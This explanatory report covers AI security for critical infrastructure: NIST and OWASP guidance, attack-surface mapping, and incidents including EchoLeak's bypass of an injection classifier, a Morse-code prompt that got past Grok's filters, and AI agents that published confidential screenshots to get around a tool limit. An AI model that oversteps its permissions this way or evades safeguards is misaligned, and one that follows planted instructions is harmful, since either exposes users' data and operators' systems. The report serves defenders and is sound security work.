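# Securing AI Systems with NIST and OWASP Guidance, and the Risk AI Adds to Critical Infrastructure

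## What has to be protected, and what NIST and OWASP each publish

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on systems built around artificial intelligence (AI) models. These systems have the usual security problems, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers, and others that arise because a model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. An attacker can tamper with the data, mislead the finished model through its inputs, or misuse the model's permissions. The consequences are more serious when the system belongs to a power company or a hospital, where a fault can injure people.

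AI models are broadly either predictive or generative. Predictive AI classifies, forecasts or flags anomalies, such as abnormal vibration in a pump. Generative AI produces text, images or code. The best-known examples are large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text and which read and produce language. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) both publish guidance on securing predictive and generative AI.

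### The parts of an AI application

Suppose a water utility gives its maintenance staff an assistant built on an LLM. When an engineer asks about a failing pump, the assistant looks up the manual and past repair records, suggests a cause and opens a work order. Whoever secures the assistant has at least seven parts to protect, even though the engineer sees a single program.

Security practitioners sort possible harm to each part under three headings. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means nobody has changed the information or the system's behaviour without authority. Availability means the system works when people need it. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the web page of a project to choose safeguards for AI, uses the same three headings and lists training data, model weights and configuration settings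 among the components to protect.

Training data are the examples developers use to produce a model. For the utility's assistant, they include a great deal of public text and, if the utility adapted the model to its own needs, its maintenance records. Those records can leak even if nobody copies the files, because models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. Tampering with the data, known as data poisoning, also damages the integrity of the model, and the damage may show only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Availability matters least from day to day, since a trained model runs without its training data, but the utility would notice the missing data when it tried to retrain the model or trace a fault.

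Training produces the model weights, the numbers (billions of them in a typical LLM) that determine how the model responds to an input. The weights are stored in ordinary files, so a thief who copies the files has the model and can experiment on it in private to find inputs that defeat it. If the utility started from a model whose weights are already public, keeping its own weights secret protects only what the utility added. An attacker who swaps or edits the files changes how the assistant behaves, and no engineer can spot the change by reading the numbers. The assistant stops working if the files become corrupt or the company that hosts the model has an outage.

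Each time the engineer asks a question, the application assembles a prompt, which is the text given to the model. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, the engineer's question, the earlier conversation and any material the application has fetched. The model receives all of this as one stream and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other content. An attacker who can get text into the stream may therefore be able to steer the model, an attack called prompt injection. Staff can breach confidentiality by pasting in secrets that an outside host then stores. A flood of very long prompts can use up the computing capacity and make the assistant unavailable.

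Some of that stream is retrieved documents, here the manuals and repair records. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches such documents when a question is asked so that the model can answer from them. A carelessly built search index can give an engineer's assistant a personnel file that the engineer has no right to open. A false entry in a repair record can lead to a false answer, and an entry that contains instructions to the model is an indirect prompt injection. If the index fails, the assistant may keep answering from its training alone, and the engineer may not notice that it is no longer using the manual.

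An LLM by itself only produces text. It affects other systems only when the surrounding software treats certain outputs as requests and carries them out through connected tools, such as a database query, an email account or the work-order system. An AI agent is a system in which the model chooses and carries out such actions to reach a goal. An email tool can send confidential data to the wrong address. A tool with write access can alter records nobody meant to change, and one that runs in a loop can tie up the system it calls.

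Tools log in to other systems with credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens). An attacker who reads a credential can log in directly, without going through the model. An attacker who can change the credential's permissions can quietly give a read-only tool write access. If a credential expires or is revoked, the tool stops working, which is a nuisance in an office but more serious if operators have come to rely on the tool.

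The servers, processors, operating systems, networks and logs that support all this face familiar risks. An intruder who controls the server can read the prompts, replace the weights or switch the service off, so all other protections still depend on conventional security.

### Attack surface, critical infrastructure and operational technology

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system, take something out or change how it behaves. For an AI system, it depends on what the model is connected to at least as much as on the model itself. If the utility's assistant could only answer questions from a fixed set of manuals, an outsider would have few ways to reach it. If it could also read incoming email, anyone who knew the address could send text to the model.

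Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, health care and communications whose failure would seriously harm the public. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, whereas information technology (IT) handles data. At a water utility, the billing database is IT, and the controller that opens a valve when a tank reaches a certain level is OT.

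IT and OT call for different priorities. If a utility's billing server goes down overnight, invoices go out late, so shutting it down to contain an intruder is often sensible. A controller that stops, or responds a few seconds late, may let a tank overflow. OT engineers therefore tend to put safety and continuous operation ahead of confidentiality. They also keep equipment for decades and often cannot interrupt a process to install an update. An AI system can affect OT without a direct link to it, for instance when an operator changes a pump setting on the advice of an assistant that runs on the office network.

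NIST treats cybersecurity, supply chain, operational technology and AI as separate disciplines that an organisation has to bring together. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a NIST notice about a draft on enterprise risk, lists all four among the disciplines whose findings executives should be able to compare.

### Two publishers with different jobs

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurements, standards and guidelines. It is not a regulator, and private firms mostly follow its AI guidance by choice. Its process is slow and open. Staff publish a concept, hold workshops, issue drafts and take comments. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that more than 6,500 people contributed to one recent draft on AI and cybersecurity.

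NIST publishes several types of document, each with a different use. A taxonomy supplies names and categories. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives engineers a shared definition of terms such as "poisoning". A framework sets out the work of managing risk without prescribing particular safeguards. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) covers all kinds of AI risk, including security. Its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) covers cybersecurity under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

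A profile tailors a framework to one technology or sector. NIST has published a profile for generative AI, drafted the Cyber AI Profile, which applies the CSF to AI, and proposed one for critical infrastructure. According to KPMG, NIST intends organisations to use the CSF, the AI RMF and the Cyber AI Profile together.

Controls are specific safeguards, such as restricting access or keeping logs. NIST catalogues them in Special Publication (SP) 800-53, which it wrote for information systems of any kind. An overlay selects and adapts controls from that catalogue for one kind of system. NIST plans five overlays for AI, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST also publishes SP 800-218A, on secure software development, for people who build models.

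OWASP is a non-profit whose volunteers have written free guidance for software developers since 2001. Most of its work on LLMs and agents comes from its GenAI Security Project. Its best-known format is the "Top 10", a ranked list of risks with advice on reducing each, but it also publishes testing guides and other practical material. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced a new Top 10 for LLM applications and took in the Agent Control Standard, which concerns enforcing limits on agents while they run. A developer with limited time can start at the top of an OWASP list. A NIST taxonomy is less useful for that because it classifies attacks without ranking them.

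OWASP says its GenAI project has more than 30,000 members, but that figure counts members on LinkedIn. Far fewer people write for the project, with "hundreds" of experts contributing to the 2026 list. Security companies, including F5 and WitnessAI, sponsor the project, and it maintains a directory of the AI security market. Companies that sell defences therefore help pay for the work of identifying the risks. This doesn't prove that any ranking is skewed, but it is a reason to ask what a ranking is based on. For the 2026 edition, the project weighed its contributors' judgement against thousands of recorded incidents, which is a better basis than opinion alone.

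OWASP maps its 2026 list to NIST's guidance, so a team can start with an OWASP risk and look for matching NIST material. OWASP also offers a separate crosswalk to established security and compliance frameworks.

### The main documents and their status

| Document | Date | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5 | September 2020 | Catalogue of security and privacy controls for any information system | Final |
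| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | Organises the management of AI risks | Final, under revision |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | February 2024 | Organises the management of cybersecurity risks | Final |
| NIST AI 600-1, Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | Applies the AI RMF to generative AI | Final |
| NIST SP 800-218A | July 2024 | Secure development practices for generative AI models | Final |
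| NIST AI 100-2e2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* | March 2025 | Taxonomy of attacks on AI and of mitigations | Final, successor in draft |
| NIST SP 2400-102e2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning* | November 2026 | New edition of the taxonomy, with a focus on agents | Draft, comments due December 18 |
| NIST IR 8596, Cyber AI Profile (project now "Cyber SI Profile") | December 2025 | Applies the CSF to AI | Preliminary draft, comments under review |
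| NIST control overlays for AI (COSAiS, now COSIS) | Concept August 2025, first outline January 2026 | Select SP 800-53 controls for five uses of AI | In development |
| NIST AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure | April 2026 | Risk practices for infrastructure operators | Concept note |
| NIST IR 8621, workshop on AI incidents | November 2026 | Findings on managing AI incidents | Final |
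| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Ranked risks of AI agents | Published |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Announced September 2026 | Ranked risks of LLM applications | Current edition |
| OWASP Agent Control Standard | Announced September 2026 | Enforces limits on agents at run time | Newly adopted by the project |

A final NIST publication may not contain practical instructions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces IR 8621, a report of what more than 400 workshop participants discussed, and leaves updates to NIST's incident-response guidelines for future work. A concept note mainly describes what NIST intends to write. A draft is usable for planning, but a company that copies its wording or numbering into a contract may have to revise the contract later. NIST marks many drafts "ipd", for initial public draft.

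As the table shows, NIST has finished its general catalogue of controls and its general frameworks, but not the overlays, the Cyber AI Profile or the critical infrastructure profile that would adapt them. Infrastructure operators would most want help with this adaptation, but those choosing safeguards now have to do much of it themselves.

The revision of the AI RMF has a partly political origin. In the online text of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST notes that the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which concerns protecting AI systems from attack.

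### Why recent NIST titles use "SI"

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29, 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Anyone looking up these documents will therefore find both sets of terms.

AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses human abilities, but the order covers far more than that. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows the existing definition of AI in US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. This definition includes a program that forecasts tomorrow's water demand, so one of NIST's planned overlays is for "Predictive SI".

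Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the order does not apply to documents agencies had already issued. The old titles therefore remain in use beside the new ones. On October 20, NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS but left the earlier papers unchanged. The web page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still offers a draft titled "Cyber AI Profile". The surest way to find it is by its number, IR 8596.

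Readers can't track NIST's attack taxonomy by report number, because NIST changed the number and kept the title, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The 2025 edition is AI 100-2e2025, and its draft successor (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin, 2026) is SP 2400-102e2026. NIST (2026) announced the draft as a report on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", its term for AI agents.

OWASP, which is not a federal agency, still writes "AI". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that many laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires do too. An organisation may have to track both terms for the same system. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella found in early December that even some federal departments' web pages mixed the two terms. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative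 language on a definition of Super Intelligence, so "SI" and "AI" may not always cover the same systems.

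## Mapping what an AI system adds to the attack surface

Securing an AI system starts with an inventory of its parts and a map of the data that flows between them. A team should make both before deployment, when removing a risky connection only requires changing a diagram. Once staff rely on the connection, they are likely to object to its removal.

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (the Cyber AI Profile) describes the "novel, expanded, and altered attack surfaces" that come with AI. These include the AI's supply chain and the other systems and data it relies on. An attack surface can change even when existing systems and data stay the same. An archive of old repair notes poses little danger while only people read it, but its wording becomes a security concern once a model with access to tools starts reading it.

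### The inventory and the data-flow map

NIST's draft lists what to record: "AI models, APIs, keys, agents, data", together with their integrations and permissions, according to the law firm Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An API lets one program call another, and a key is the password the calling program uses. The National Law Review reports that NIST also wants organisations to map AI data flows from end to end, which helps them enforce boundaries between networks and notice unusual traffic.

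The most detailed advice for OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. It tells operators to list both the AI and the components that rely on it. For example, a fault in a forecasting model also causes faults in a maintenance schedule that depends on its forecasts.

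Take an invented water utility that is adding two AI systems. One is a maintenance assistant of the kind already described, which reads manuals, work orders and supplier emails and can open work orders. The other is a predictive model that flags abnormal pump readings. A first inventory might look like this:

| | Maintenance assistant | Pump model |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | LLM agent | Predictive AI |
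| Reads | Manuals, work orders, supplier emails | Pressure, flow and vibration readings |
| Runs in | A model provider's cloud | The pump vendor's cloud |
| Logs in to | Document store, mailbox, work-order system | Database of plant readings |
| Can do | Open work orders, reserve spare parts | Send alerts to operators |
| Outside companies | Model provider, firm that built the assistant | Pump vendor, its cloud host |
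| If it fails | Engineers search the manuals themselves | Operators rely on fixed alarm limits |

The map joins these entries with arrows. For each arrow, the utility records who can put data in at the start, which network boundaries the data crosses and what the system at the end can do with it. A supplier's email can come from anyone who knows the address. It crosses from the internet into the office network, enters the assistant's prompt and may end in a work order. A pump reading starts at a sensor, goes into the plant's database, leaves for the vendor's cloud and returns as an alert on an operator's screen.

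### How AI widens exposure

The email's route has no real counterpart in older software. A conventional work-order system stores and displays a supplier's message, and unless the program has a bug, the wording does not affect what the program does. When an LLM reads the message, the wording can steer the program through prompt injection. Anyone who can write to a source the assistant reads could therefore have some influence over its tools, including an intruder in a supplier's mailbox or a contractor who typed a note into a work order two years ago. CISA and its partners list prompt injection as a risk specific to AI, in addition to ordinary security risks.

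The pump model takes numbers as input, so nobody can send it an instruction. But an attacker who can alter the readings may be able to hide a failing bearing by making the model give a wrong output, an attack called evasion. Getting access to the readings is usually harder than sending an email.

An attack becomes easier if the model adds new connections. The readings have to leave the plant to reach the vendor's cloud, and CISA and its partners are particularly concerned about AI that introduces attack paths into OT from the internet. A utility may acquire such a path without asking for one, since some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The data that leaves is also a target, because an attacker who finds a plant's operating data collected in one place can use it to plan a more precise attack on the equipment. A model trained on momentary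 readings such as pressure may also retain patterns that would otherwise have been lost. A carefully designed plant network can send data to the vendor without giving it a way in, but the utility first has to know that the connection exists.

Each connection also needs a login. The invented utility now has at least four software accounts, three for the assistant and one for the pump model. An employee may notice a strange login on their own account, but no employee uses these accounts, so a strange login is easier to miss. Broad access would let the assistant answer any engineer's question, but it may also let a junior employee, or an attacker who has injected a prompt, use the assistant to reach what their own account would block. If the assistant shares an account with staff, the logs won't show who did what. The agencies want logs to record the AI under an identity distinct from those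 of users and other machines. How best to do this for agents is still partly a research question. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists more research on managing agents' identities as a policy option in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026).

The new accounts connect the utility to four new companies, listed in the table. Each has its own staff and suppliers, and each can change its product after the utility has approved it. The model provider may replace the model behind the assistant. The pump vendor may add an AI feature in a routine update, which makes the inventory out of date even though the utility has bought nothing. CISA and its partners advise operators to get contract terms that require vendors to disclose AI features and let operators switch them off.

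Some exposure can't be seen from inside one organisation. If twenty utilities rent assistants from twenty software firms that all use the same model provider, the region has a single point of failure that appears as only a modest entry in each utility's inventory. A flaw in the shared model could let one attack work against all of them. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that one attack on the hardware and software behind AI could spread across several industries. The article adds that the US is especially exposed to supply chain disruptions because frontier AI companies and computing resources are concentrated there. ARI complains that the AI sector, which lacks formal status as critical infrastructure, has no mechanism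 for mapping its assets or sharing information with government. Without one, the twenty utilities have no easy way to learn that they share a provider.

Staff changes matter as well as software changes. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss a safety problem because the AI didn't flag it. This makes existing attacks more damaging, though it doesn't give attackers a new way in. If the invented utility's operators can still judge a pump by its sound, temperature and gauges, an attacker who disables the pump model causes only an inconvenience. Five years later, when those operators have retired and their replacements have been trained to work from alerts, the same attack might stop the pumps. Somebody therefore has to test the claim in the bottom row of the inventory, for example by running a shift without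 the AI.

Employees may also be using AI tools that are not listed in any inventory. An engineer who pastes a network diagram into a public chatbot has given an outside company the kind of material that CISA and its partners call highly valuable to attackers, because diagrams and asset lists stay accurate for years. The agencies recommend logging traffic to AI services and tracking what data leaves, which should also catch some unapproved use, though not an engineer who photographs the diagram with a personal phone. Asking staff which tools they use, without threatening punishment, probably finds more unapproved use than a ban does.

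### A rough count of the paths

Suppose the utility first planned a more ambitious assistant than the one in the table. It would read six sources that outsiders can write to or tamper with: supplier emails, manuals, work orders containing contractors' notes, customers' leak reports, web pages and uploaded inspection reports. It would also have four tools, one each for opening work orders, reserving spare parts, sending emails and changing the maintenance schedule. An instruction hidden in any source might trigger any tool, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 source-to-action pairs.

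The utility then isolates the leak reports, web pages and inspection reports by having a separate copy of the assistant, with no tools, read them. Staff read that copy's answers. The utility also removes the tools for sending email and changing the schedule. That leaves three sources and two tools, or 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. Either step alone would have left 12. Because the number of pairs is the number of sources times the number of tools, modest cuts to both can remove more pairs than a drastic cut to one.

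This count is an illustration, not a NIST or OWASP metric, and it would make a poor score. It ignores severity, so reserving the wrong gasket counts the same as opening a work order that sends a crew to shut down a main pump. It also ignores how easily an attacker can reach each source. Email is one of the three sources that remain, and anyone can email the utility, whereas few people can alter a manufacturer's manual. The pump model adds nothing to the total because it has no tools, although a missed alarm could do more harm than any false work order. The count also leaves out stolen passwords and outages at the model provider.

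The count also doesn't account for one path feeding another. The assistant both reads and writes work orders. If it copies a malicious instruction from an email into a work order, it may read the instruction again the following week, after somebody has deleted the email. Isolation can fail in a similar way when an employee copies an answer from the assistant without tools into the one that has them.

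The multiplication is still useful for comparing two versions of the same design and for getting a team to check whether anyone needs each pair. For example, very few people need an assistant that can change the maintenance schedule based on the content of a web page.

### Is adoption outrunning the safeguards?

A utility that works through all this can at least understand its own risks. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published on December 3, 2026, looks at US infrastructure as a whole. It argues that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to protect against the risks.

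Utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, with higher stakes. They write that a failed AI model at a bank may produce an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility may cut off power or water.

They add several reasons to expect AI to be harder to manage than other new technology. Investment is going to a handful of companies, much as it did in cloud computing, where large outages have already shown the danger of concentration. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when something goes wrong or to reverse course. AI is also becoming essential to running the grid and communications networks, while the data centres that run AI in turn depend on power, water and telecommunications.

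The two-way dependence deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a failure on one side can disable what the other side needs to fix it. If a grid operator uses a cloud model to balance loads, a power failure that takes down the data centre also takes away the tool the operator would use to manage the failure. Backup generators can keep the data centre running for a while, but that helps only if its telecommunications links to the operator stay up as well. The data centre that hosts the invented utility's pump model might even buy its cooling water from the utility. An ordinary inventory lists what the utility depends on, so it would omit this unless someone also asked who depends on the utility.

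The comparison with the 1990s is most useful for showing that a system connected quickly takes decades to secure. It is weaker as a forecast, because utilities going online then had little experience of cyberattacks and little guidance, whereas operators today have both, even if much of the AI guidance is unfinished. The bank example also exaggerates the contrast, since an AI failure in payments could do far worse than trigger a fraud alert. The comparison also assumes that AI is already deeply embedded in infrastructure operations, which the available figures can't confirm.

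The best-known US figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), covering December 2025 to early May 2026, reports a latest national rate of 19.8%. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. TechInformed reported a slightly later national figure, just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026, from a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

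Comparisons with earlier years need care because the survey question changed in November 2025. It previously asked about AI used "in producing goods or services" and now asks about "any business function", which is much broader. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, while over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of that rise is probably real, and some may come from the new wording.

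None of these sources gives a figure for power or water utilities. Transport is the nearest infrastructure sector with a published ranking. In the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national Census data from November 2025 to February 2026, transport lags in AI use, along with agriculture and construction. A separate survey of individual workers gives similar results for office industries. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), generative AI use at work is highest in finance and professional services, and its yearly growth is fastest in manufacturing.

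Even a figure for utilities would not show how they use AI. A utility that uses AI to draft customer letters and one that uses it to adjust chlorine levels would both answer yes to the Census question. The rate is also a share of businesses, not of people served, and many water utilities belong to local governments, which a business survey is poorly suited to count. Pendleton and colleagues need a measure of how many control rooms depend on AI, and nobody seems to have published one. There is pressure to increase that dependence, however. According to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the White House's AI Action Plan directed infrastructure providers to build AI into their daily operations.

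The evidence that safeguards lag is firmer, at least on the government's side. Federal agencies had to assess AI risks in each critical infrastructure sector by January 2024. They delivered the assessments, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that none fully covered the six basic activities of a risk assessment. GAO recommended better guidance for the agencies, and as of February 2026 it listed March 31, 2027 as the estimated completion date for that work. Someone securing a water utility today therefore can't expect to start from a thorough federal assessment of AI risks in the water sector.

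Evidence about the operators themselves is more limited, and some of it comes from vendors. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are adding security monitoring to their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security. The claim still deserves weight because such a company sees inside many plants, but an independent measurement would be stronger evidence. Overall, Pendleton and colleagues are probably right about the direction, but the size of the gap remains unknown.

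### When AI reduces exposure, and when to leave it out

A map of what AI adds to the attack surface should also count what it removes. GAO's experts agree that generative AI can expand the attack surface, but GAO also reports that defenders use it to find vulnerabilities in source code and search large amounts of network data quickly. A small utility could not have afforded the staff to do this by hand.

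AI may also replace a riskier arrangement. Suppose the invented utility has been paying a contractor to log in remotely and check the pumps, using a password that several people share. If the pump model does that job from a one-way copy of the readings, and the utility closes the contractor's account, its exposure has probably fallen. Most of that reduction comes from closing the account, and a utility that keeps the old login as a backup has the risks of both the login and the model.

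Similarly, finding a flaw doesn't make a system safer until someone fixes it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, James Lindsay suggests that AI may be uncovering vulnerabilities faster than companies and governments can patch them, and links a run of technology outages in November 2026 to the rush to patch. The problem is worse in OT, where updates often have to wait. A plant that can't install patches can use a longer list of known weaknesses to decide what to disconnect, but the weaknesses remain.

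Operators should therefore consider whether to deploy AI at all. CISA and its partners tell them to check first whether an established technology would meet the need. In their example, an AI system for a fictional generator must predict failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. Setting such targets in advance gives the operator grounds to reject an AI system. If a fixed vibration alarm would catch nearly as many failing pumps as the invented utility's model, the utility should buy the alarm, which needs no cloud connection.

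The agencies say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The concern is reliability as much as security, because an LLM can invent a plausible reading even without an attacker. The same reasoning applies to any AI whose mistakes could cause physical harm before a person or an independent safety device could intervene.

Some operators lack the capacity to secure an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) is a volunteer project for small and rural operators that lack money and security staff. Its organisers suggest that such operators may gain more from removing complexity and connections than from adding security products, a principle they summarise as "if you can't protect it, disconnect it". The project runs until December 10, so this is still a starting assumption rather than a finding, but it is a sensible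 one. A utility with one part-time IT employee can't review an agent's logs or keep up with a vendor's changes, so it shouldn't take on a system whose safety depends on that work.

Refusing part of a system is often enough. The invented utility could keep the assistant but remove its tools, so that engineers still ask it about manuals but open the work orders themselves. This would reduce the number of source-to-action pairs, as counted above, to zero. A doctored manual could still lead the assistant to give bad advice, but an engineer would have to read the advice and act on it before it could affect a pump.

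## What recorded incidents show about the risk

Recorded incidents are the best way to check which parts of an attack surface attackers really use, but people use "AI incident" to mean three different things.

In an attack through deployed AI, the attacker gets in through the victim's own AI system or something connected to it. In an AI-assisted attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool, and the target can be a server with no AI on it. In an AI accident, an AI system causes harm without anyone attacking it.

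An AI-assisted attack would still have happened if the victim had never deployed AI. Only attacks through deployed AI and AI accidents are therefore direct evidence that deploying AI enlarges the attack surface. Accidents count because they show what a system's permissions allow. If an agent can publish confidential files by mistake, an attacker who steers it can probably make it publish them too.

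OWASP's incident round-ups don't separate the three. Its list for the second quarter of 2025 includes a deepfake voice scam against banks and Sony Music's takedown of deepfake songs alongside a prompt injection that leaked data from ChatGPT (OWASP, 2025). The list also combines documented attacks with flaws that researchers found. Claw Times reports that the eight incidents in the round-up for early 2026 include an agent that deleted an inbox's contents and a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Anthropic's Claude. OWASP files the Mexican breach partly under "Excessive Agency", its category for AI applications with more power to act than they need. This category is an odd fit because the attackers were the ones using the AI, and the agencies had no way to limit it. The lists are useful for finding examples, but OWASP selects the entries (six for the second quarter of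 2026), so their number doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

### Attacks through deployed AI

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract internal data by sending a single email, without logging in or needing the recipient to click on anything. The email was an indirect prompt injection, and it worked only because the attack chained together several bypasses of Microsoft's defences. One got past the classifier Microsoft had built to catch such injections, and another defeated a safeguard that removes suspicious links.

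EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), an attacker could have used it to obtain chat histories, documents and files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the news became public, and customers didn't have to do anything. There is no evidence that anyone used it maliciously. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle describes it as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but this is accurate only in that the flaw affected a real product. EchoLeak does show that a single email can make a widely used assistant expose its user's data.

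Criminals exploited Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. For this connection, Drift held OAuth tokens, credentials that let one program act inside another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce accounts between August 8 and August 18, 2025. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

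On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, but the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google switched off the email integration and told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised. A company that had replaced only its Salesforce credentials would have left its other Drift connections exposed, and it could find them quickly only if it had a list of them.

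Nothing in the advisory suggests that the attacker misled a model, so the Drift incident is not evidence about prompt injection. Larsen and colleagues don't explain how the tokens were first stolen, but once the attacker had them, a chat window with scripted replies and the same tokens would have exposed the same records. The incident could fairly be called an ordinary supplier breach, but it is still good evidence for one part of the risk from AI products. Companies buy these products largely because they connect to company data, and somebody has to protect the credentials that come with those connections.

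Security companies have described two newer cases more briefly. Pavanello (2026) reports a cryptocurrency theft that researchers documented on May 4, 2026. The attacker wrote an instruction in Morse code to get past input filters, and the AI model Grok decoded it and carried it out. IOActive's *IOA State of AI H2 2026* (2026) mentions that attackers took over Instagram accounts through a Meta support bot, and treats this as a failure of least privilege.

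In both cases, unlike in EchoLeak and Drift, attackers abused a deployed AI system's power to act, which led to lost money and lost accounts as well as leaked data. The Grok theft also shows a weakness of filters, since a capable model can read encodings that a simple filter can't. Better filters might have stopped that message, but limiting what the AI could do without a separate check would also have helped against later messages in any encoding.

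### When nobody is attacking

PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists one of the larger AI accidents on record, a September 2026 case in which AI agents that write and test software published more than 13,000 internal screenshots on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents made the images public to get around a limit in their tools. The screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and showed billing records, treasury screens and unreleased features.

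Most of the images appeared under developers' personal GitHub accounts, so a company that watched only its own account would have missed them. The usual access rules might not have helped either, since the agents apparently used accounts that were allowed to publish. The error was choosing to publish confidential material, which a human developer would usually know not to do.

PointGuard AI sells AI security and gains from alarming numbers, and the figure counts screenshots that anyone could have seen, not ones that criminals are known to have used. Even so, the case supports the concern about agents' permissions. The agents already had access to the images and a way to publish them, so an attacker would have needed to add only an instruction to get them.

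### AI as the attacker's tool

GAO's November 2026 report gives two examples of AI-assisted attacks, both from industry reporting. In the first, from June 2026, an attacker built a laboratory to test malicious software against security products. Several AI agents searched security research for new techniques, matched them to known frameworks, tried them in test environments and reported the results, much as a software company might organise its quality testing.

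In the second example, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack on devices with basic security gaps, namely weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). The attacker reportedly got into several of the devices with credentials stolen in earlier incidents.

Neither example depends on the victims using AI. A utility that banned AI from its premises would have been just as exposed to the February attack, but multi-factor authentication would have made it much safer. GAO's policy options accordingly include better use of fundamental security practices. In such cases, AI lets more people exploit old weaknesses more quickly.

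The clearest infrastructure case took place in Monterrey, Mexico, where an attacker broke into the water and drainage utility's office network in January 2026 as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and deploy the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models for analysis.

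According to Cybersecurity Dive, when the attacker turned to the utility's OT, Claude recognised one server as a gateway to industrial equipment, although it had no instructions about industrial systems. It found a login page that asked for a single password, studied the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords from factory defaults and details about the utility. It tried them, but none worked.

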